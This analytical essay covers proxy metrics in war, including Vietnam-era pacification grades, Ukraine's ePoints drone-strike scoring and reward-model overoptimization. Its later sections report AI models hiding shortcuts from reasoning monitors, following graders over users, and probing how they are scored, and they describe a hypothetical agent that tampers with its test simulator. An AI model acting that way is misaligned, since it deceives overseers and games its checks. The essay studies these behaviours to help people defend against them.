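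Blanken and Lepore prove a general version of this result. Whenever the agent maximizes an imperfect metric and the principal thinks the agent might be aligned, the principal overestimates the true value. The proof assumes that better circumstances raise both the metric and the true value, that any reading could have come from either an aligned or a misaligned agent, and that the reading does not change the principal's mind about the agent. Real leaders might grow suspicious of a score that looked too good, which would shrink the error. In Vietnam that suspicion came late. According to official statistics, the war had reached the crossover point by December 1966, and in November 1967 the American commander, General William Westmoreland, was still announcing light at the end of the tunnel.

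A ranking program fits the metric-maximizing type almost by definition, since it has only its formula to follow. Leaders who know this can correct for it, in the example by subtracting 10, but only if they also know how far the program has shifted effort towards strikes. A dashboard that displays only the score does not show this.

Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Cheating rates varied so widely in Gray Swan's tests that a ministry could be running something close to either type. Blanken and Lepore's result implies that this uncertainty is enough to make leaders too optimistic about a metric-maximizing system. Software may be worse than the agent in their model, which knows more about the war than the principal does, because a program may know only what its sensors supply. It may also tamper with its own scorer, which their model does not cover because it leaves out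 false reporting.

### What a second indicator does

Suppose that staff survey how safe civilians are, with a result equal to *x* + *p* plus a random error, and combine it with the strike metric in a single score. Each unit of effort put into protection raises the score by the survey's weight, and each unit put into strikes raises it by the strike metric's weight. The force's best plan is therefore to put all its effort into strikes unless the survey carries more than half the weight, in which case it should put all its effort into protection. In practice the returns on each activity diminish, so the shift would be more gradual, but a token weight for the survey would still do very little.

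The force cannot influence the survey's error, so the error does not affect the incentive. A noisy indicator can therefore give a force good incentives even if it gives leaders poor information.

Equal weights look like a fair compromise, but they produce the worst combined score for anyone trying to read it. Here are the results when *x* is 4, leaving out the survey's error:

| Effort | Strike metric | Survey | Average | True value |
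|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strikes | 14 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Even split | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All protection | 4 | 14 | 9 | 14 |

The average is 9 in every row, while the true value ranges from 4 to 14. Leaders who see the two indicators separately can work out nearly everything, because the gap between them shows how the force has divided its effort, and their sum, minus the ten units of effort, is twice *x*.

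Adding a second indicator that also rises with strikes, such as enemy vehicles burned, does not correct the strike metric's error. However staff weight the two, the force still gains most from striking, and the combined score still overstates the true value by 10. Averaging them cancels some of their random error, which makes the score steadier but does not reduce the overstatement. Adding such indicators can also leave a better one with little weight. If staff give equal weight to nine indicators that rise with strikes and one survey of civilians, the survey makes up 10 per cent of the score.

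Another option is to score the force by whichever indicator is lower. In the example, the force then scores best with an even split between strikes and protection, which is worth 5 more than all strikes and 5 less than all protection. This is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows which indicator to trust, but the plan then depends on the bad indicator as well as the good one.

### Choosing indicators for the border war

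Blanken and Lepore advise leaders to look for measures that respond to the force's choices in the same way as the political goal does, in as many circumstances as possible. A single number will rarely manage this, so staff do better to choose indicators that fail for different reasons. For the campaign against the militia that shelled border towns, they might choose these:

| Indicator | Who records it | How it can mislead |
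|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | The army | Crews count decoys, or the militia buys more |
| Shells landing in border districts | Police and hospitals | The militia is saving ammunition |
| Children attending school there | The education ministry | Officials reopen schools to show progress |
| Militia seen within 20 kilometres of the border | Foreign observers | Fighters have hidden their weapons and stayed |

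No single trick improves all four indicators. The militia can stop firing for a month, but families will not return home if they expect the firing to start again. The army controls only the first count, so an officer who wants a better report cannot produce one at will.

In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Jahara Matisek and Robert Schafer similarly recommend that the United States judge the foreign forces it trains by indicators those forces cannot fake. They write that American officials spent years giving optimistic assessments of Afghan and Iraqi forces based on rising troop numbers and readiness rates, which hid "ghost soldiers", corruption and dependence on contractors. They suggest that instead of counting the mechanics they have trained, advisers test a prediction, such as that mentoring a logistics battalion for 18 months will keep more of its vehicles running.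 If it does not, the advisers may have found corruption in the supply of parts. Working vehicles are harder to fake than course certificates, although a commander can still borrow trucks for an inspection.

A program that ranks options needs a single score, so staff may have to combine indicators for it. People judging the campaign can compare several indicators, so they should see each one separately, alongside any combined score, and pay most attention to those that have diverged. If the number of launchers destroyed keeps rising while schools stay empty, for example, staff need to explain why.

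Using more indicators also has drawbacks. Manheim thinks that combining imperfect measures can at least reduce their faults, but he also points out that complicated metrics may motivate people less and are a burden on everyone who uses them. A long list is also easy to quote selectively. If a campaign is making no progress and each of ten unrelated indicators is as likely to rise as to fall, at least one will rise in 99.9 per cent of months, and a spokesman can announce it. Fixing the list in advance and publishing all of it, at least within government, makes selective quotation harder.

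### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In Vietnam, the United States tried judging a war by many indicators. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the American mission began the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, an American adviser in each district graded every hamlet, a settlement smaller than a village, from A for fully pacified to E. A separate category covered hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The advisers considered guerrilla attacks and political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health, schools, welfare and economic development.

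According to Mushen and Schroden, the system covered 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets a month and grouped the answers under six main factors. History News Network says it produced 90,000 pages a month. Nobody could read that much, so staff reduced it to scores and then to one "overall pacification number" for the most senior officials. Mushen and Schroden argue that this removed the local detail that gave the ratings their meaning.

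The army hired outsiders to find out whether the grades were any good. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, questioned advisers in 40 districts. Separate teams of Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers used the interviews to grade the hamlets again. They then calculated how closely the new grades matched the advisers', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

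| Source of the new grades | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | Not compared | Not compared |

The advisers' grades were almost unrelated to what residents said. The two were within one letter of each other in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 per cent. Advisers were also more optimistic than the other sources, mainly about development.

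Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound" for the whole country and for districts, and reasonably reliable on security trends, but they did not trust individual indicators in individual hamlets. The low figures, which make this verdict seem generous, partly reflect the difficulty of the test. The interviewers could not safely visit the worst hamlets, and 82 per cent of those they visited were graded B or C, which left little variation to match. The new grades were also rough. Pool and colleagues stressed that they were testing whether observers agreed, since nobody had an independent standard of how pacified a hamlet was.

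The researchers found no sign that advisers inflated their grades as their tours went on, so this metric seems to have avoided the worst fault of the body count. Many of the errors they describe are more ordinary. Some advisers gave hamlets an E for health because medical teams never visited, although residents could easily reach a government clinic five kilometres away. The full guidelines allowed credit for the clinic, but the advisers had relied on the shorter worksheet. Workload may also have mattered. Nine of the ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets came within one letter of the researchers' grades on average, compared with two of the five who had 80 or more.

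Studies like this one led the United States to hire consultants to replace the advisers' impressions with a formula. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the formula from old computer tapes and uncatalogued papers for *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017). From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated all five grades as equally likely, then updated those odds with each answer and converted the result into a score between 1 and 5, rounded to a whole number. It then merged the 19 scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

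Each merger lost information because the computer averaged the two scores and rounded down, so a 5 and a 2 became a 3, the same as two 3s. The odds behind the updates were also unreliable. The designers had asked officers in the field to estimate them, and the answers varied so much that they threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest.

Air planners used the final grade, among other things, to choose where to bomb. Two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades, because a score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5. Hamlets just below a cut-off were significantly more likely to be near a strike in the following months. This gave Dell and Querubin a natural experiment, in which they could estimate the bombing's effects by comparing hamlets on either side of a cut-off.

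The bombing helped the Viet Cong. Going from no strikes to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 38 per cent. It also made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active and the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Access to primary school fell by 16 points. Worse security then lowered the next quarter's grade, which made more bombing likely. These estimates apply to places near a cut-off, where planners had no detailed intelligence about valuable targets and the grade could change their decision.

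Here the ratings did reflect the damage. Dell and Querubin consider the data noisy but reasonable, and scores tended to fall during the period they studied, which they would not expect if advisers were feigning progress. The failure was in how planners used low grades. The 169 questions covered politics and economics as well as security, but planners received one letter grade for each hamlet and could respond to it with bombs. The grade did not show whether a hamlet had scored badly because of guerrillas, weak local government or poverty. It also did not show that the previous quarter's bombing had made things worse.

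Dell and Querubin checked their findings against military records and an opinion survey by Vietnamese interviewers, both separate from the hamlet ratings, and found similar patterns. American staff had much of the same material at the time. Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, came closest to using it well. Mushen and Schroden describe how, in his regular reports on the war, he looked for patterns across hamlet ratings, body counts and written accounts from the field.

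Bithorn (2014) defended the system in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, arguing that the coalition in Afghanistan paid too much attention to enemy activity and should adopt something similar. There is a good case for asking villages about schools, taxes and local government, but a much weaker one for combining the answers into a single letter grade, particularly if software will use that grade to choose targets.

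### Several reward models

AI developers have tested the same remedy under more controlled conditions. A reward model replaces human judgement during training, so it has the same role as the strike metric in the example. The remedy is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models that score each answer together, in the hope that one model will catch another's mistakes.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a larger reward model in place of the true human judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They selected answers using the small models and checked the results with the large one. Besides averaging the small models' scores, they tried two more cautious methods, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. When they generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the cautious methods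 almost stopped higher scores from leading to worse answers, and improved results by up to 70 per cent over a single model. This held even when they made a quarter of the training labels wrong.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. Reward models that performed equally well on familiar data could give very different scores to the new kinds of answers that training produced. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members came from separate initial training runs than when the members differed only in the final stage. But some faults survived in every ensemble. For example, the reward models all scored lists too highly, so the AI system learned to write lists. Taking the lowest score does not correct this kind of fault, because all the scores are too high for the same reason.

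Averaging several models helps much less when their errors are correlated. If *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of the error in their average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single model. Five models therefore cut the typical error to 45 per cent of its original size if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 77 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can never bring it below 71 per cent.

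Modern language models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore provide a weaker cross-check than it seems.

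How an error relates to the goal matters too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses what happens when someone selects ever higher scores. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more, selection keeps improving the true value, even as the score becomes useless for telling the top options apart. In another case, where the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest when the true value is lowest, selecting for higher scores drives the true value towards zero.

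Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a possible remedy but leave it to future work. How the proxies are combined would matter a great deal when errors are rare but enormous. If one of five models overrates a target by 100 points, the average is 20 points too high, which may be enough to rank that target first. Using the lowest or median score would avoid the error, provided the other models did not make it too.

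If a targeting cell runs five reward models trained on the same officers' judgements, it has something close to one indicator with less noise. If those officers all undervalued a bridge that refugees need to get home, all five models will probably undervalue it too. A count of the families who have crossed the bridge is cruder than any of the models, but it does not depend on the officers' judgements.

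## Changing, withholding and re-weighting indicators

Even a well-chosen set of indicators gets worse with use, because the people being ranked learn what it leaves out. Manheim advises organizations to set a date for reviewing each metric and to name events that would trigger an earlier review. Staff can also make the indicators harder to game by replacing them on a schedule, setting their weights at random, keeping some secret, or choosing the measure only after the activity being assessed. Each technique has drawbacks, usually that it is less fair or that units take longer to learn how they are doing.

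### Four ways to move the target

Scheduled rotation replaces indicators on known dates. In the border war, staff might count children in school this quarter and traders in the markets next quarter. Units know what is being measured, so rotation is reasonably fair and feedback stays quick, but they can also start working on the new number as soon as it is announced. Manheim expects a new indicator to delay gaming only for a while, and he warns that a new source of data can fail in less obvious ways than a familiar one.

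Rotating indicators also interrupts the record. If school attendance was at 60 per cent of its pre-war level in June and market trade was at 80 per cent of its pre-war level in July, nobody can tell from those figures whether life in the district has improved. Staff have to collect both figures for a few months to link them, so frequent rotation adds a lot of work. Setting the rotation dates in advance stops a commander from dropping an indicator just as it starts to show bad results.

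Staff can publish the list of indicators but set their weights at random. Manheim thinks this makes gaming harder and less rewarding. It can also seem unfair, since rewards depend partly on luck, and people may make less effort when they cannot tell what will be rewarded. Random weights also fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

Choosing an indicator at random changes behaviour only if the force being scored dislikes risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether leaders score the force that divides ten units of effort between strikes and protecting civilians by the strike metric or by the survey of civilians. Putting everything into strikes adds either ten points or none, while an even split always adds five. Both choices average five points, so only a force that dislikes risk has a reason to prefer the even split. A unit that could not survive a month without new equipment would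 probably split its effort. A program that maximizes its average score would behave exactly as if each measure had half the weight. The draw still saves work, because staff need to collect only the indicator that comes up and can check it more thoroughly.

Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but cannot guess the indicator. Manheim's example is an exam, where students know the subject but not the questions. A held-out indicator is a stricter form of secrecy, because staff watch it but never use it to train, rank or reward whatever it checks. In the border war, they might hold out the number of mobile phones that connect at night in the border villages. If the army reports more and more destroyed launchers but the number of phones does not recover, staff have a reason to investigate.

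A secret indicator resists gaming well at first, but it gives units no feedback, and it would be unfair to deny an officer promotion over a number she had never heard of. It also becomes easier to game over time. According to Manheim, people work out what earns rewards, and managers who know the secret may have their own reasons to leak it. He recommends using a secret indicator once and then changing it.

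A held-out indicator can lose its value even if nobody leaks it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a ranking model and keeps the one that does best on the held-out indicator. Because that version was picked for its score, part of its lead will be luck, and the developer needs a different indicator to judge it.

If evaluators choose the measure after the event, nobody knows beforehand which number to game. Evaluators can also look for attempts at gaming and disregard them. But feedback comes late, and officials can pick whichever measure justifies what they have already decided. Manheim suggests limiting their discretion by publishing a list of indicators beforehand and allowing only an uninvolved third party to drop some or change their weights. Units then have a reason not to game an indicator, because it might not be counted if they do.

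This technique does not suit a ranking program, which needs a formula before it can rank anything. Staff can still rescore last quarter's recommendations by what turned out to matter.

### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

The closest working example is Ukraine's "Army of Drones: Bonus" programme, usually called ePoints, which has repeatedly re-weighted its targets in wartime. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, dates its pilot to August 2024, under the civilian Ministry of Digital Transformation. By mid-2025 the programme covered more than 420 drone units.

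A unit that wants points for a strike has to film it. It usually uploads two videos to Delta, the military's shared battlefield information system: one from the attacking drone as it approaches and one from a surveillance drone that shows the result. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv then check thousands of claims a day and decide whether each target was hit or destroyed. A damaged tank earns 20 points and a destroyed one 40. A rocket launcher can earn up to 50, and capturing a soldier earns ten times as much as killing one.

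Units spend their points in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. A Vampire, a heavy drone that carries a 15-kilogram warhead, cost 43 points according to *Politico*, a Euromaidan Press summary of Politico's reporting. The government pays the manufacturer, and these purchases add to the central supply. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year.

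Civilians own the scheme, but the General Staff influences its priorities. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched it as minister for digital transformation, told the BBC that his team could propose changes based on the data, but that military strategy was always the foundation. Shevko describes monthly meetings between leading drone commanders and then commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi, where the values caused heated debate. Magzter's *WAR GAMES*, an excerpt from TIME, gives Fedorov a larger role, describing the algorithm as one he controls.

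Fedorov later became defence minister, and the Ministry of Defence took on the programme's development. He lost that post in July 2026. Orlova (2026), in *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's Defense Ministry*, reports that his replacement, Yevhen Khmara, had commanded the security service's Alpha special operations centre. Alpha received 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded in a monthly ranking published by Petrov in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*, which put it first. This shows why a force might want someone with no stake in the ranking to approve changes to point values, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

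The Armed Forces of Ukraine also have a new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. The points scheme has continued even though the people who first argued over it have been replaced. On 4 December 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one.

### What a casualty is worth

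Published accounts disagree about how many points a Russian infantryman has been worth. Shevko gives the original value as 3, and TIME quotes Fedorov as saying that it rose from 4 to 6. But Fedorov elsewhere said the same increase was from 2 to 6. Brave1 also gave those figures to the BBC, and they appear in a New York Times account carried by Firstpost. The best-supported sequence is 2, then 6, then 12.

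Sources disagree on the dates. The New York Times puts the rise to 6 in October 2024 and the rise to 12 in May 2025. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, says the reward doubled in September 2025, as does Laichter.

Both dates for the last increase could be right. In June 2025, Shevko described the value as "up to" 12 points. The Star's *Points for the kill* (2025), a New York Times reprint, said that two soldiers hit on a motorcycle on 19 July were worth up to 24 points together, but Brave1 told the BBC in July that a soldier was worth 6. Most likely, 12 was the maximum from about May and became the ordinary value in September. Petrov also gives 12, in an article that mentions points for unmanned supply missions. The scheme seems to have added those points in September, so the change that month probably did not raise the value to 24.

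Assuming that the price of a Vampire and the value of a tank stayed the same, the changes had this effect:

| Probable period | Points per infantry casualty | Casualties needed to buy a Vampire | Casualties worth one destroyed tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2024 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| From October 2024 | 6 | 8 | 6.7 |
| From September 2025 | 12 | 4 | 3.3 |

Fedorov says the rise to 6 points doubled the number of Russians killed in a month. The government has also reported doublings over longer periods. Digital State UA says drone units inflicted more than 18,000 casualties in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. In a summer 2025 announcement quoted by UNITED24 Media, the government said confirmed kills of enemy assets had doubled since the scheme began more than ten months earlier.

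These claims are hard to reconcile. If the value rose in October 2024 and casualties doubled within a month, casualties must have stayed roughly level from then until the following September. If TIME is right that the change came only a few weeks before its interview, the doubling started from a different baseline, which the government has not published.

Casualties did rise later. *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports a record of more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in March 2026 and links the increase to the higher reward. That is nearly twice the September figure, but the increase took six months rather than one.

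### Distortions and replies

The original values encouraged drone teams to chase armoured vehicles, sometimes while Russian infantry were getting dangerously close. Shevko reports that the rise to 6 points, which resulted from one of Syrskyi's meetings, was meant to correct this incentive.

Another correction took longer. In June 2025, Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, complained that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth only 3.2 points, about a quarter of the maximum for an infantryman, despite being far more dangerous. He also said that units no longer had an incentive to hunt the air defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft. In April 2026, ten months after Shevko published the complaint, the ministry announced that Russian drone operators would be worth twice as much as infantrymen. By then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine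 turns war into a video game*, the analyst Michael Kofman was describing the fighting as mainly a contest between the two sides' drone units.

Changing point values does less to curb behaviour caused by the competition itself. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and that others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Each practice can raise a unit's score without improving the defence as a whole.

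Much useful work also earns no points. A drone's camera may fail just before impact, or the surveillance drone may be busy directing artillery. One regiment flew missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that earned nothing because nobody could film the result. New units are at a disadvantage because they need drones to earn the points that buy drones. Some units that did earn points waited months for delivery, which weakened the quick feedback the scheme was supposed to give.

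The government has responded to some of these gaps by rewarding more kinds of work. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*, the scheme was extended to reconnaissance and ground robots, and then to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, notes that evacuating a wounded comrade by robot now earns more than hitting an infantry position. The ministry also gives a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems. This is close to choosing the measure after the event, because nobody can list in advance the inventions that will deserve a bonus.

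Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large charity that supports the armed forces, makes the deeper objection that a table of coefficients now sets priorities that should come from the commander and the situation. He asks why Ukraine is losing towns and villages if its drone units have become so much more effective. In a column summarized in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he says that no indicator rewarded pilots for holding the city of Pokrovsk by controlling the supply routes with drones and keeping Russian troops from going round its flanks.

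The 7th Air Assault Corps (2025), which was defending the Pokrovsk area, counted 1,456 Russian casualties there in August 2025 and 1,851 in September, a rise of 27 per cent. That could mean that the defence was getting stronger or that more Russians were attacking, and a points table that rewards casualties gives more points in either case.

Deynega's goal would be hard to write into the scheme. Dozens of units contribute to holding a city, many of them by preventing attacks, so any division of credit would be partly arbitrary. A commander can instead assign drones to the flanks and accept that they will earn few points. This works only if the unit's supply does not depend too heavily on points. Shevko reports that many units got only about 20 per cent of their drones through the scheme in mid-2025, which left commanders considerable room to do this.

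Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames selfish commanders for the distortions and says they are a minority. He describes working with a National Guard brigade to destroy three vehicles, and says each commander then insisted that the other take the credit. DT Next's *Gamifying the war* reports that another officer from his regiment told the New York Times that they were "not chasing after points". Soldiers from two other brigades told the BBC that they liked the scheme.

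Fedorenko is probably right that most commanders want to win more than they want points. In Blanken and Lepore's terms, they are aligned agents, and a flawed metric does much less harm when most agents are aligned. But his example also shows that a commander who gives another unit the credit gives up drones as well. The scheme could reduce that loss by splitting points between units that work together. Replacing selfish commanders would also help, but the ministry can change a rule faster than it can find those commanders.

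### The goal of 50,000 a month

In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, which would exceed the number of replacements Russia could send. He told the defence ministry and the armed forces to guarantee that level, mainly with drones. Although a civilian leader set this target, it is still a proxy for Ukraine's political objective, which is for Russia to stop fighting on terms that Ukraine can live with. Heavy losses are supposed to bring that about.

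The reasoning resembles that behind the crossover point in Vietnam, though Ukraine has better evidence because it films individual hits. Russia is also fighting a conventional war, in which a shortage of soldiers can limit its offensives. Kofman told the Washington Post that losses at the spring 2026 rate kept Russia from building reserves and might slow its operations, but that killing Russian infantry would not by itself win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, another analyst, thought Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would not run out of them.

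The threshold is uncertain. In mid-2025 Robert Brovdi, the commander of the drone unit Madyar's Birds, said that Ukraine needed to inflict 30,000 to 35,000 losses a month to balance Russian recruitment, as 112.ua reported. Russia can respond by recruiting more people or attacking less often, and either would change what a given number of casualties achieves. The published totals combine the dead with the seriously wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

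Fog makes it harder for drones to find soldiers, so the number of soldiers reported hit can also fall just when the danger is rising. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk under fog. The number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell from 688 the day before to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*.

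Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the drone forces, one branch of the military, hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November and more than 50,000 over the whole autumn. Even if all branches together hit 50,000 in a single month, ministers would still have to ask whether Russia had become more willing to settle.

### The missing comparison group

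Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the rise in Russian casualties the points caused. Nearly 95 per cent of Ukraine's drone units had joined by April 2026, and the government seems to have changed the values for all of them at once, so no similar group kept the old values for comparison. Over the same period, Ukraine's drone units received far more equipment. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under.

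The reason for the changes makes their effect harder to measure. The government raised the reward for infantry because Russia had started sending forward more small groups of soldiers on foot and on motorcycles. With more infantry in the open, drone units would probably have hit more of them even without the higher reward. Anyone who simply compares the months before and after the change will credit the whole increase in hits to the points.

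Randomization could have separated these causes. Manheim points out that giving different weights to different groups helps evaluators compare incentives. The ministry could have introduced the 12-point value in a random half of the brigades and in the rest six weeks later. Russian tactics and the weather would have affected both halves about equally. The delay might seem unfair to the brigades that waited, and units might move drones to where they earned more points. But six weeks is short compared with the ten months that passed before drone operators got their higher value.

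Such a trial would still measure only casualties. To learn whether the points helped the defence, the ministry would also need to compare held-out indicators, meaning outcomes that earned no points, such as ground lost, supplies delivered or Ukrainian soldiers killed in each sector. Al-Majdalani argues that any change to the points is a strategic decision that deserves debate, and publishing this comparison would inform that debate.

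Units also choose which videos to submit. Two US Army lawyers write in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the footage has a legal benefit because reviewers can use it to check whether an attack was lawful. But they note that published accounts do not specify whether units must submit everything they film, so a unit might leave out a questionable strike. The verified total could then be accurate while the archive misrepresents how units fight.

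This also matters for AI, because the defence ministry says the archive already supports the training of AI models. A model trained to recommend targets from this material alone would learn from few missions that earned no points and from plenty of strikes that earned many. Changing the points table later would not remove the old values from a model that had already learned them.

### Rotation and trained AI systems

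A change to the weights in an ordinary ranking formula takes effect immediately. If staff reduce the weight for launchers on Monday, Monday's ranking uses only the new weight. In a trained system, what was learned from earlier rewards stays in the parameters. Developers therefore have to distinguish between changing the measures used in training and changing the measures used to check the finished system.

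*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example of what happens when a check becomes part of training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

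The written reasoning had been a useful indicator partly because training did not reward or punish its contents. Penalizing the reasoning encouraged the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A military developer could make the same mistake by penalizing a planning model whenever its reasoning mentioned a risk to civilians, instead of penalizing the plans that created the risk.

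Rotating the indicators used as training rewards seems like a way to keep a model from fixating on any one of them. Ideally, the model would learn the purpose the indicators share, but it might instead learn to detect which indicator is in use and optimize for it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the second tendency. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. A model with this tendency could adapt to a new indicator as soon as it learned that the grader had switched to it. The study covers only one run, and safety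 training might change the result.

More varied training could even encourage a system to seek reward, according to a mathematical framework published in December 2026. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues model why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for high-scoring outputs. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

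Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a system for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same indicator, a trick that works only on that indicator can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer rotates evenly through 50 indicators, each such trick can earn a reward only 20 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn one in every round. Rotation may therefore suppress the individual tricks and strengthen the habit. If all 50 indicators tracked the real objective well, serving that objective would also be rewarded in every round, so the quality of the indicators matters more than their number.

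Nobody has yet shown that rotating military indicators has this effect, but the prediction is a good reason not to rely on rotation during training as a safeguard. Random weights don't avoid the problem either. Training on them rewards roughly the same behaviour as training on their average if the model cannot see the weights, and if it can see or infer them, it can adapt to them.

Rotation is more promising for checking a model after training. The model cannot have adapted to an indicator left out of its training, unless that indicator closely resembles one that was included. In the border war, staff could train a planning model on past assessments of strikes, then check its recommendations against the number of returning families one month and damage to water pipes the next. If the developer later retrains the model to do better on those checks, staff will need new indicators.

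Staff also need to hide the checks from the system itself. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to find out how they were scored. A planning agent that can search the headquarters' files might find a list of held-out indicators even if nobody meant to reveal it. Staff should therefore store the list and its results on a separate network, and keep them out of the instructions, reports and logs that the agent can read or that developers might use to train its successor.

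## Limiting how hard the system pursues any one indicator

Hiding an indicator limits what a system can aim at, and a separate setting controls how hard it aims. Suppose a headquarters scores strikes by the number of launchers destroyed. If staff use the score only to discard the worst half of 20 proposals, a modest flaw in the score will do modest damage. If software searches a million combinations of target, weapon and timing for the highest score, the same flaw may determine the result, because the search will find the combination whose score the flaw inflates most.

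*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the example of a software agent that maintains an electricity grid to illustrate how the same objective can become dangerous when the agent pursuing it is more competent. The agent's owners score it on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent would do little harm, since nobody would accept its changes. A very capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the number of outages but make a catastrophic blackout more likely, and then alter the simulator so that its code still passed.

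### How true value rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a system pursues a proxy harder. As in the experiments with several reward models, a large "gold" model replaced human judges, and smaller proxy models were trained on its judgments.

They measured how hard a system pursued an indicator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from where it started. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new system is than the old one to give an answer, averaged over the new system's answers. A divergence of zero means the behaviour hasn't changed. The formulas use the square root of the divergence, *d*.

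One way to optimize is best-of-*n* selection, in which the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward then follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects how fast the answers improve at first and β how fast the proxy's flaws catch up. The true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and is back at its starting level by *d* = α/β. Beyond that point the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized them at all, although the proxy score is still going up. For reinforcement learning the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

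For best-of-*n* selection the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each value of *d* corresponds to a number of options. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the results are:

| Options compared | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at half the best distance still gives three-quarters of the possible gain, which in this example means comparing 6 options instead of 150. Overshooting by the same distance also loses a quarter of the gain, but a system that keeps going eventually loses all of it and ends up worse off than when it started. It is therefore safer to search too little than too much when the location of the peak is unknown.

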